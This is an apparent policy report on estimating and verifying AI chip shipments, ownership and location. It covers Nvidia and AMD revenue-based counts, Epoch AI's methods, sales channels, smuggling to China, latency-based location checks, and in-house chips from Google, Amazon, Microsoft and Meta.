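Nvidia publishes detailed revenue figures but only occasional unit totals. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of that in its first quarter of production shipments. An outsider would need a price per package to convert Rubin's revenue into a chip count. The $20 billion would represent about 400,000 packages at $50,000 each, or about 286,000 at $70,000. These prices are illustrative, and some of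 the money probably paid for other parts of the system.

Nvidia has also changed how it divides its data center revenue. For the quarter that ended in October 2025, it reported $43.03 billion for computing products and $8.19 billion for networking, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. In May 2026 it began dividing the revenue by customer instead. The Hyperscale category covers the big cloud and internet companies, and the other covers smaller AI clouds, industry, governments and other businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports gaming GPU sales as a separate segment*.

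Nvidia's quarterly table in the new format does not separate computing revenue from networking revenue, so an outsider using it has to guess the computing share. If that share is still 80 to 85 percent, as in recent years, computing revenue in the latest quarter was between $86 billion and $91 billion. The share may now be lower, because networking was growing much faster than computing when Nvidia last reported both.

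Companies can also move between customer categories. In May 2026 Nvidia reported Hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the quarter just ended. Three months later it revised that figure to $43.1 billion because it had moved one company into the category. Total data center revenue for the quarter did not change.

Nvidia is often vague about unit counts. In May 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that AI developers and large cloud companies had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of Blackwell GPUs, according to CIO Dive. That could mean 200,000 or 900,000, and the count could be of dies or packages.

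AMD's shipments are harder to count because its data center revenue combines Instinct accelerators with ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split. AMD has reported that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024, and that MI300 series revenue passed $1 billion in a quarter for the first time in the second quarter of that year. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that Instinct made up about 47 percent of data center revenue at the end of 2024 and between 25 and 40 percent in the second quarter of 2025.

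The prices are uncertain as well. Epoch AI assumes that the MI300X, AMD's main accelerator in 2024, sold for $10,000 to $15,000. If all $5 billion had come from that model, AMD would have sold between 333,000 and 500,000 of them. AMD also sold other models at other prices, so the uncertainty is wider than that range. AMD could determine the actual prices and quantities from its invoices.

Cambricon, a Chinese designer, publishes how many units it makes and sells, which AMD does not. Its 2025 annual report gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, according to Epoch AI, so about 10,000 units went into stock. Epoch AI uses the report's growth rates to calculate that Cambricon made 25,042 units in 2024 and sold 38,943. If both figures cover the same products, roughly 13,900 of the chips sold in 2024 must have come from earlier stock.

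Even these exact numbers need interpretation, because they count data center accelerators and small chips for embedded devices equally. Epoch AI assumes that the 2024 difference consisted of the small chips, which puts their average price at 471 yuan, or about $65. At that price, Cambricon's 2025 revenue from the small chips corresponds to 7,204 units. That leaves 110,232 units of its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, at an average of 58,760 yuan. Epoch AI rates each Siyuan 590 at 0.26 of an H100, so the year's sales came to about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

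### Estimating Nvidia's shipments from its revenue

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments with the following calculation for each model:

chips = computing revenue × share from hardware × the model's share ÷ average price

Nvidia reported data center computing revenue of $11.3 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion for the next year and $102.3 billion for the year after that. It reported another $111 billion for the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, to October 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of this revenue came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

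Epoch AI then splits the revenue between models, relying mostly on executives' remarks on earnings calls. Hopper made up about 80 percent of the revenue in 2023 and 2024. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70 percent of computing revenue in the next quarter. Epoch AI combines similar products, such as the H100 and H200, and counts sales of the L40, a cheaper data center chip, as zero because so little is known about them.

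Prices are the weakest part, since Nvidia does not publish a price list. Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set a range for each model. For Hopper in 2025, the range is $22,000 to $30,000. For Blackwell chips in rack systems, it is $33,000 to $42,000 for the first version and $38,000 to $49,000 for the later one. Some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more than the chips inside them. In one breakdown, the difference was 38 percent for an eight-chip H100 server. But other companies assemble most Nvidia servers, so Epoch AI allows for the difference by widening its price ranges.

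The last step is to divide revenue by the price per chip. The $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025 comes to about 262,000 chips at $42,000 each, or 333,000 at $33,000. The difference in price alone makes the second estimate 27 percent higher than the first, before accounting for any uncertainty in the $11 billion.

Epoch AI says it is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in those for any other designer. Most of the 90 percent ranges in its database run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

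### Comparing the estimate with Nvidia's own totals

In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI multiplied Nvidia's computing revenue by Hopper's estimated share and got about $126 billion. That would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each, too many to round to 4 million, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Epoch AI therefore preferred the higher price, and its full model gives 4.3 million chips.

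The match between Epoch AI's estimate and Huang's figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI used those figures to set its prices. According to its notes, it raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of them. Its changelog reports that in January 2026 it found a programming error that had made the prices for those years too high. Correcting the error pushed the estimated number of chips above Nvidia's total, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and ended with almost the same number as before.

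The model does less well on Blackwell, which is a better test. Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million packages through October 2025, 1.6 million of the first version and 940,000 of the second. Huang's figure was 3 million, so the estimate was about 15 percent low. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because Huang said 6 million dies and 2.54 million packages would be about 5 million.

Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but this can explain only part of the gap. The 300,000 extra Hopper chips in its model are worth roughly $9 billion, which would buy about 220,000 Blackwells, less than half of the 460,000 missing from the model.

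Prices that are too high in the model could explain the whole discrepancy. Dividing the model's Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion by 3 million packages gives an average price of $33,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the first version. Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper variants than the model assumes, or given larger discounts.

The gap of 460,000 Blackwells could also come from the definition of a shipment, since Huang said "shipped" without defining it. At Epoch AI's prices, Nvidia's computing revenue in the quarter to October 2025 would have bought about a million Blackwells, so 460,000 is roughly six weeks of sales. If Huang counted packages when they were finished and Nvidia booked the revenue six weeks later, both numbers could be right.

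The model's total of 6.84 million chips is only 2 percent below Huang's 7 million because its two errors partly cancel. That is accurate enough for studying the industry. But an error of 460,000 packages in one generation is far too large for an agreement concerned with clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, and this error is for the designer whose sales outsiders know best. Errors for other designers can be much larger. For example, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure.

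Estimating chip shipments from revenue is also getting harder. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to keep prices it had already agreed, and it plans new prices in its fiscal year beginning in early 2027. It has not said how large the changes will be. If prices rose 10 percent and outsiders kept dividing revenue by the old prices, they would count 10 percent too many chips. Nvidia also expects its revenue from ordinary processors to more than double that year. It has also signed $32 billion of agreements that give it a share of smaller cloud companies' rental income, which is revenue that doesn't come from selling new chips.

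### What a shipment report would contain

An agreement could define a shipment as the transfer of a finished accelerator package out of the designer's control, whether to another company or to a data center. Including data centers would cover in-house chips, which are not sold. The shipment date would be the day the package left, and a later entry could record its arrival.

| Field | What the report would record | Whether the designer already has it |
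|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact product, dies per package, memory, rated speed | Yes |
| Quantity | Packages shipped, plus stock at the start and end of the period | Yes, though contractors may hold some of the stock |
| Date | Departure and arrival | Departure yes, arrival often, installation rarely |
| Identifiers | Serial number of each package and of its server | Package numbers yes; server numbers mainly when it sells the server |
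| Destination | First buyer, delivery address, final data center | First buyer and address yes; final data center often not |

The model field lets a monitoring body convert packages into H100-equivalents and distinguish cheap chips from powerful ones. Stating the number of dies per package would prevent the confusion over Huang's 6 million figure. The designer would not need to reveal prices, which companies guard closely. Outside estimates have to guess at prices, which causes much of their error.

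Stock belongs in the report because it allows a simple check:

closing stock = opening stock + packages finished − packages shipped − packages scrapped

A designer that left shipments out of its report would have to show the packages in a warehouse, claim to have scrapped them, or understate its production as well. An understated production figure could conflict with the records of the packaging plant and the memory companies. Cambricon already publishes two of the figures needed for this check.

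Serial numbers would let inspectors match individual chips in the designer's report with the cluster registers in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. They would also prevent double counting when a server maker reports the same packages under the same numbers, and keep a replacement for a faulty chip from looking like an addition to the stock.

Designers could complete the destination field least often, because the delivery address in their records may be a server maker's factory.

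## What a designer knows about its customers

Where a chip ends up depends on what the designer's customers do with it. As many as four organizations can be involved with one working accelerator: the first buyer, the owner, the host that provides the building, power and cooling, and the end user.

Sometimes one company fills all four roles, as Meta does when it buys chips from Nvidia, installs them in its own building and runs its own models on them. For OpenAI, the roles are split among several companies. According to Epoch AI, Oracle owns many of the chips that OpenAI uses and leases its data centers from other companies. The host is then Oracle's landlord, and if Oracle bought the machines from a server maker, Nvidia invoiced that server maker, a fourth company.

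A data center can also have more than one owner. Epoch AI notes that developers or outside investors co-own some of xAI's data centers and will co-own Meta's planned Hyperion site.

An agreement would need these names for different purposes. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would have states register clusters by location, which the host knows. Its limits on training runs would matter most to end users. The first buyer is the only one of the four a designer can always name.

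### One chip through Nvidia's sales channels

Suppose Nvidia sells a Blackwell package to a large cloud company that builds its own servers. Nvidia's records contain the company's name, the package's serial number, the delivery address and the date. If the company later moves the server to another country or sells it secondhand, Nvidia issues no new invoice and may never hear about it.

When Nvidia sells a chip package to a server builder such as Dell or Lenovo, the invoice names the builder, and the delivery address is probably an assembly plant. The builder knows which server the package went into and who bought that server. Nvidia may also know the customer if the order is large, because the biggest cloud companies negotiate with Nvidia even when another firm assembles the machines.

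The builder might sell the server to a distributor instead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* names TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as three major distributors. The distributor would normally pass the server to one of many small resellers around the world, which would sell it to the company that will own it.

| Sale | Buyer on the invoice | What Nvidia's own records contain |
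|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to cloud company | Cloud company | The owner and the first delivery address |
| Nvidia to server builder | Server builder | The builder and the delivery address |
| Builder to distributor | Distributor | Nothing new unless a partner reports the sale |
| Distributor to reseller | Reseller | Nothing new unless a partner reports the sale |
| Reseller to customer | The owner | Nothing new unless a partner reports the sale |

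The longest route has four sales, and Nvidia is a party to one of them. Its contracts may require partners to report who they sell to, but the terms are private. Nvidia could also learn who has a particular chip if the holder makes a warranty claim or a support request.

A reporting rule could fill some of these gaps with little added burden. Covering the large server builders and the three distributors would add perhaps a dozen companies, all with professional accounting departments. Resellers would be much harder to include because there are so many of them.

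### What Nvidia and AMD disclose about their buyers

Nvidia tells investors when a few customers account for a large part of its revenue. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, three direct customers accounted for 14, 11 and 11 percent of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or roughly $42 billion together, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), a news report on the accounts. Nvidia did not name them.

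According to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026), one direct customer accounted for 16 percent of Nvidia's sales in the previous quarter, and the three largest accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent over the first half of the fiscal year. The combined share of the largest three fell from 44 percent to 36, but they may not be the same three companies.

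A direct customer is a first buyer, which can be a cloud company that assembles and runs its own equipment or a server builder that supplies several cloud companies. The three percentages therefore do not give the shares of the three largest owners. Nvidia's separate breakdown by type of customer comes closer to showing ownership. Nvidia assigned $60.1 billion of the same quarter's revenue, 52 percent of the total, to the Hyperscale category.

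Nvidia has published similar shares for years, but the definitions have changed. In the quarter to July 2024 it attributed about 45 percent of data center revenue to "cloud service providers". From January 2025 it attributed around half to "large cloud service providers", a group that Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A year later it attributed slightly over half to "hyperscalers", which its finance chief said meant its top five customers. Epoch AI counts Meta among the five, so by its count the category grew by one company while its share barely changed.

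Epoch AI assumes that the shares of data center revenue Nvidia attributes to the largest cloud companies include chips bought through server makers. So much Nvidia hardware passes through intermediaries that these companies' direct purchases alone could hardly make up half of that revenue. If the assumption is right, Nvidia can identify the eventual buyer for at least half of its data center sales, far more than its invoices would show. It has not explained whether it gets this information from partners' reports, its own negotiations or estimates.

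Nvidia also has some knowledge of end users. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year that ended on January 25, 2026, refers to "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that the company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia did not give the amount, and the user is so large that its suppliers would probably mention it. The passage does not suggest that Nvidia could attribute revenue to a company renting a few hundred chips.

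Outsiders have to estimate how much each cloud company bought. For 2025, Epoch AI assigns about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle. It starts from analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024 or early 2025, and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's published revenue shares and each company's capital spending.

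Public information leaves it unclear how many Nvidia chips Meta bought in 2024. In January of that year, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips. The research firm Omdia later estimated that it bought 224,000 Nvidia chips. Meta may have changed its plans or switched some orders to Blackwell, or Omdia's estimate may have been about a third too low. Nvidia's records could probably settle the question, with help from the server builders.

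Even less is public about AMD's customers. Epoch AI relies on estimates from 2024 that most of AMD's Instinct accelerators went to Meta and Microsoft, and it applies those shares to 2025 because it has nothing newer. The shares will need revising, because AMD announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several years, starting in the second half of 2026. AMD would know the first buyer of every Instinct chip from its sales records, as Nvidia does for its own chips.

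### Rented computing power

The companies that train some of the most capable models own very few chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. A register of chip owners would therefore list almost no chips under either developer's name.

The evidence about how much they use comes from the users themselves. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, and it estimated 1.9 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips by dividing the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server and other computing equipment:

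H100-equivalents = power ÷ watts per chip × speed relative to an H100

An H100 needs about 1,453 watts on this basis, so OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast, so a fleet of only GB200s would equal 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI's actual fleet is a mixture. Epoch AI assumes that it resembles what Nvidia was selling at the time and estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

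Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing that spending by rental prices gives 1.64 million, 6 percent lower. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, where power gives 384,000 and spending gives 506,000.

The figures for Anthropic are weaker. Epoch AI estimates that it could use more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based largely on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from an OpenAI memo for its investors. By that measure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year, or a mistake by OpenAI might explain the difference. OpenAI also had a motive to influence how its investors saw its rival.

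The two developers together used perhaps 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide for that date.

The same computing power can also be rented more than once. Microsoft rents it from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, although it owns many chips. When a cloud company rents out computing power it has rented, the owner's customer list may name that company instead of the AI developer an inspector wants to identify.

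It can be unclear who the user is. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service, the model belongs to OpenAI, Microsoft supplies the chips and the business sends the questions. Epoch AI thinks this kind of use could add up to about 25 percent to the computing power OpenAI rents directly. For a rule about training, the user would probably be whoever can reassign the chips to a training run. That is often the cloud company, since the developer may have no operational control over capacity that serves its models this way.

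Only the cloud companies have the records that would identify end users, chiefly contracts and usage logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that auditors examine how much capacity each cloud company supplies to each customer. It rates such audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and notes that nobody currently uses them to verify export controls. A designer could give the auditors a list of the cloud companies to audit and the number of chips each had bought.

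### How many chips outsiders can assign to an owner

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used Epoch AI's data to measure how much can be learned about chip ownership without special access. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million (78 percent) to named companies and another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million, about 17 percent, belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

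The paper's chip count is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The difference between the two units is large for China, which bought many slow chips. Its purchases of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, cost almost $18 billion but came to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector would have to find many more physical chips than that.

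The assigned chips are also estimates, since Epoch AI did not track individual chips. It estimated Nvidia's total sales and divided them among the largest buyers by the percentages described above. Google's own TPUs, almost 4 million H100-equivalents, count as assigned because Epoch AI attributes cloud companies' in-house chips to the companies that designed them. The 3.36 million is the remainder after all the subtractions, so it includes every error elsewhere in the model.

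In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had made one such error by not properly subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips from the remainder. This had added around a million H100-equivalents to the "other" category, nearly as much as the figure for China. The error was as large as a hidden stockpile that would be a major breach of any agreement.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are either. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers facilities with about 15 percent of the same total. The catalog was meant to cover only the largest sites, so a wider search would find more. Still, outsiders can estimate who owns about five times as much computing power as they can locate.

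Epoch AI has not published newer ownership estimates to replace these figures. Its ownership comparison runs to the end of 2025, when the five largest US cloud and internet companies held 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's index of research on the subject, listed sales data updated on November 24, 2026, but no new breakdown of those sales by owner. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the 20.2 million total is well out of date, and the shares may be too.

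The index also includes a newer dataset, published in October 2026, that uses customs records to estimate where chips went. It puts 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share is nearly twice that in the ownership data. The two can differ because one measures location and the other ownership, and they cover different periods and use different methods. Customs records can show which country a chip is in without the designer's help, but not which company runs it.

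### Chips diverted to China

US export rules restrict sales of advanced accelerators to China, so some buyers there obtain them through other countries. A designer's customer records are least likely to show who ends up with these chips, because the people moving them have reasons to keep the final holder out of every document.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China through diversion and resale by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3 percent of the world's total and roughly a third of China's.

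Epoch AI combined two methods to make the estimate. The first adds up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts that total because some allegations may be false or some chips may not have arrived, then scales it up for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000.

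Most of the uncertainty in the first method comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the smuggling allegations that are true involved 100,000 H100-equivalents, the total smuggled would be 1 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent.

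Other researchers have reached compatible results. CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not independent. The ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI's gray-market calculation uses CNAS's assumptions about how many sellers there are and how much each one sells. An error in those assumptions would therefore affect all three estimates.

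The largest case so far involves Super Micro, an American server builder. On March 19, 2026, US authorities arrested its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. No court had ruled on the allegations when Epoch AI wrote.

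The $2.5 billion is the value of the sales to that intermediary. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest they believe most of the rest did too. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China.

Nvidia's invoices for these chips would presumably have correctly listed Super Micro, a large American customer, as the buyer. Super Micro recorded the next sale in its own books. A monitoring body that collected only Nvidia's records would have found nothing unusual. If it had also collected server builders' records, it would at least have seen very large sales to a single obscure buyer.

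Nvidia sometimes knows more, as it did with Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove diversion, since some chips may have been in storage, in transit or counted differently, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. But Nvidia's catalog shows that a designer can count a customer's machines after the sale if it wants to.

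Better reporting from designers and server builders would narrow Epoch AI's interval mainly by replacing the guess about how many cases go undetected. If inspectors knew how many chips each large buyer had received, they could compare that number with what they found at its sites, as in the Megaspeed case, instead of inferring undiscovered cases from discovered ones.

### Who is responsible after a resale

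US law gives designers little reason to follow their chips past the first buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended the chips for a forbidden destination or use. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

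Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, also requires an exporter to inquire before going ahead with a transaction that contains "red flags". A typical red flag is an order that makes no sense for the customer's business. The exporter may not "self-blind", meaning avoid information so that it can later claim not to have known.

In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that the intermediary did not have room to store or use the quantities it was buying. A seller that compared the order with the buyer's data center capacity would have had reason to ask questions. Nvidia, which supplied the server builder rather than the intermediary, might have seen only a rise in orders from a company whose business was growing anyway.

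Resellers outside the United States are liable too, because the rules apply to the goods wherever they go. BIS can on its own impose civil penalties on a foreign company, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and then extradition. Tracing chips through a foreign company's books is even harder, because it requires access to records and perhaps inspections abroad, which the foreign government would normally have to permit.

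The paper therefore suggests using checks of export documents only to confirm that US companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. It rates these checks as having low effectiveness alone, since a determined buyer can falsify documents. It rates stricter screening of buyers, which involves searching corporate records for links to restricted companies, as moderately effective. This screening happens before export, so it does not show where a chip is a year later.

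A seller's liability depends on what it knew at the time of the sale, but the body monitoring a compute agreement would need to know where the chip is now. A designer could therefore meet a red-flag duty without the monitoring body learning the chip's location. The registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed avoids this problem because the designer would not have to know about sales it took no part in.

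### Checking where a chip is

Another approach is to ask the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends a method based on response times. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = response time × signal speed ÷ 2

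Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away, or 750 if the signal traveled at the full speed of light. It could be in Malaysia but not in China. The signature on the reply shows that this particular chip produced it. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or signing time can add delay even when the chip is where it should be.

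The paper rates this method as highly effective and non-invasive. It uses security functions that recent chips already have, costs relatively little and gives nearly continuous information, whereas an inspection covers one day. It also needs few additional government staff, which matters because BIS has a small budget and old technology. The paper accepts that any single method can be evaded and proposes using response times to decide where to send inspectors. The method does not work well while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, since a chip has to be switched on and connected to respond.

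Designers' records would make such checks more useful. The designer can use a chip's key to link a signed answer to a model and a first buyer. Inspectors who visit a site also need a list of the serial numbers that should be there, or they can only count what the host shows them. The paper also proposes asking an owner at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, a test that would require the same list.

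Nvidia has resisted building controls into its hardware. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the company had said it could not track its products after selling them. That August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a hardwired control would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

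Nvidia also had a commercial reason. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and any sign of hidden tracking would have hurt its sales there. Reber's security argument is strong against remote off-switches but weaker against a location check in which the chip only signs a reply. Someone who stole access to that system would learn where chips are, which is sensitive, but could not use it to stop them from working.

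In December 2025 Nvidia announced software close to what Reber had called acceptable. Data center operators can choose to install an agent, a small program that reports the health, configuration and inventory of their GPUs to a service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia said it would publish the agent's code, and that the agent could only read data, not change how a GPU works. Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia would offer this feature first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger functions for signing such messages than earlier generations. The announcement is almost a year old, so the service may now cover more chips.

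As announced, the software would help an honest owner prove where its chips are. It would do little to find diverted chips, because whoever holds them could choose not to install it. If installation were a condition of sale, as some members of Congress want, a chip that never responded would be a reason to investigate its first buyer. Many unresponsive chips, however, would turn out to be switched off, broken or on networks kept disconnected for security.

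A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, which US rules generally allowed as of April 2026, with limits on certain uses and customers. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and its figure for Chinese ownership both exclude these rentals. The license requirements that Washington announced in November 2026 target this practice. A chip in a Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant would pass a location check, and Nvidia's records for it could be entirely accurate, but only the cloud company renting it out would know the tenant's name.

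## Chips that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves

Meta designs some of the chips it installs in its own data centers. It is the designer, owner, host and end user of those chips, so a reporting rule that covered only sales to customers would miss them.

Other companies do have records of these chips. Google buys most of its TPUs from Broadcom, for example, but that sale shows only Google as the customer. After that, the chips are recorded in Google's own asset register. The more of the work a company does itself, the fewer outside companies have records. If a company laid out its own chips, bought its own memory and ordered its own wafers, only the factories it used and its memory suppliers would have records of it.

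So for each program, it matters who places the manufacturing orders and who does the physical design, which means turning a description of what the chip should do into a layout that a foundry can manufacture. The four programs stood roughly as follows in late 2026.

| Program | Latest generation | Outside design partners | Volume the company has disclosed | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
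| Google TPU | TPU 8i and 8t | Broadcom; MediaTek for the 8t | None | Rent or buy |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Trainium3 | Marvell, Alchip | More than 1.4 million Trainium2 by February 2026 | Rent |
| Microsoft Maia | Maia 200 | Marvell | No regular figures | Mostly indirect, through Microsoft's services |
| Meta MTIA | MTIA 300 series | Broadcom | No regular figures | None known |

### Google's TPUs

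Google's eighth generation has two main versions, the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running trained models (inference). Ironwood, the seventh generation, was still shipping in large numbers in the autumn of 2026. In November Google announced two variants for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026). One, the 8i Max, puts two TPU chips in a single package. This will make TPU counts ambiguous, just as Blackwell made Nvidia's counts ambiguous, so a shipment report would also have to state the number of chips per TPU package.

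Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. For most of them, Broadcom then does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and manages the supply, according to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's notes on its chip sales database. Broadcom therefore has a production record and an invoice for each of these chips, while Google has the purchase record and knows where in its network the chip went.

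Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was about 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the computing power, which implies that the average TPU went from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5.

An Ironwood is rated at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. An average above that implies that some of the chips were newer. This fits what Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September, that production shipments of the 8i had begun, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

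### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI cannot start from Google's accounts, which do not show TPU purchases, so it starts from Broadcom's. The calculation resembles the one it uses for Nvidia, but it has to estimate the price from the cost of making the chip:

TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom accelerators × Google's share ÷ average price

average price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

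Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives said around 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators and the rest from networking chips. Analysts think Google accounted for about 90 percent of the accelerator revenue, or roughly $12 billion.

Google's share was easier to work out for 2024, when Broadcom had only two main customers for custom accelerators. The other, Meta, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Subtracting this from Broadcom's $8 billion to $8.5 billion leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The subtraction gets harder with each new customer, and by the summer of 2026 Broadcom was also shipping chips to OpenAI.

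Epoch AI checks the 2025 figure against Google's capital spending, which rose about 75 percent that year. If spending on TPUs rose as fast, it would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion. This is weak support for the figure, because capital spending also covers buildings and Nvidia's chips, and the share spent on TPUs may have changed.

The price is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the processor, memory, packaging and testing for an Ironwood cost $4,600 to $5,500 in total. It then assumes that Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is between 50 and 65 percent. Broadcom does not publish a margin for TPUs. The bank UBS estimated 55 percent for custom accelerators in general, and Tan has firmly rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50 percent.

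A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $14,300 at 65 percent, so the same spending by Google would buy 43 percent more chips at the lower margin. Epoch AI's central price for an Ironwood is $12,000, which agrees with two other outside estimates. A third estimate is $8,000, from a semiconductor research firm whose prices for older TPUs closely match Epoch AI's. At that price, the same spending would buy 50 percent more chips than at $12,000.

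The mix of models matters even more. Epoch AI's central price for the cheaper sixth-generation TPU is $4,100, so $12 billion would buy either 2.9 million of them or 1 million Ironwoods. Google publishes almost nothing about the mix, so Epoch AI relies on conversations with experts and industry reports, and assumes that production switches quickly from one generation to the next.

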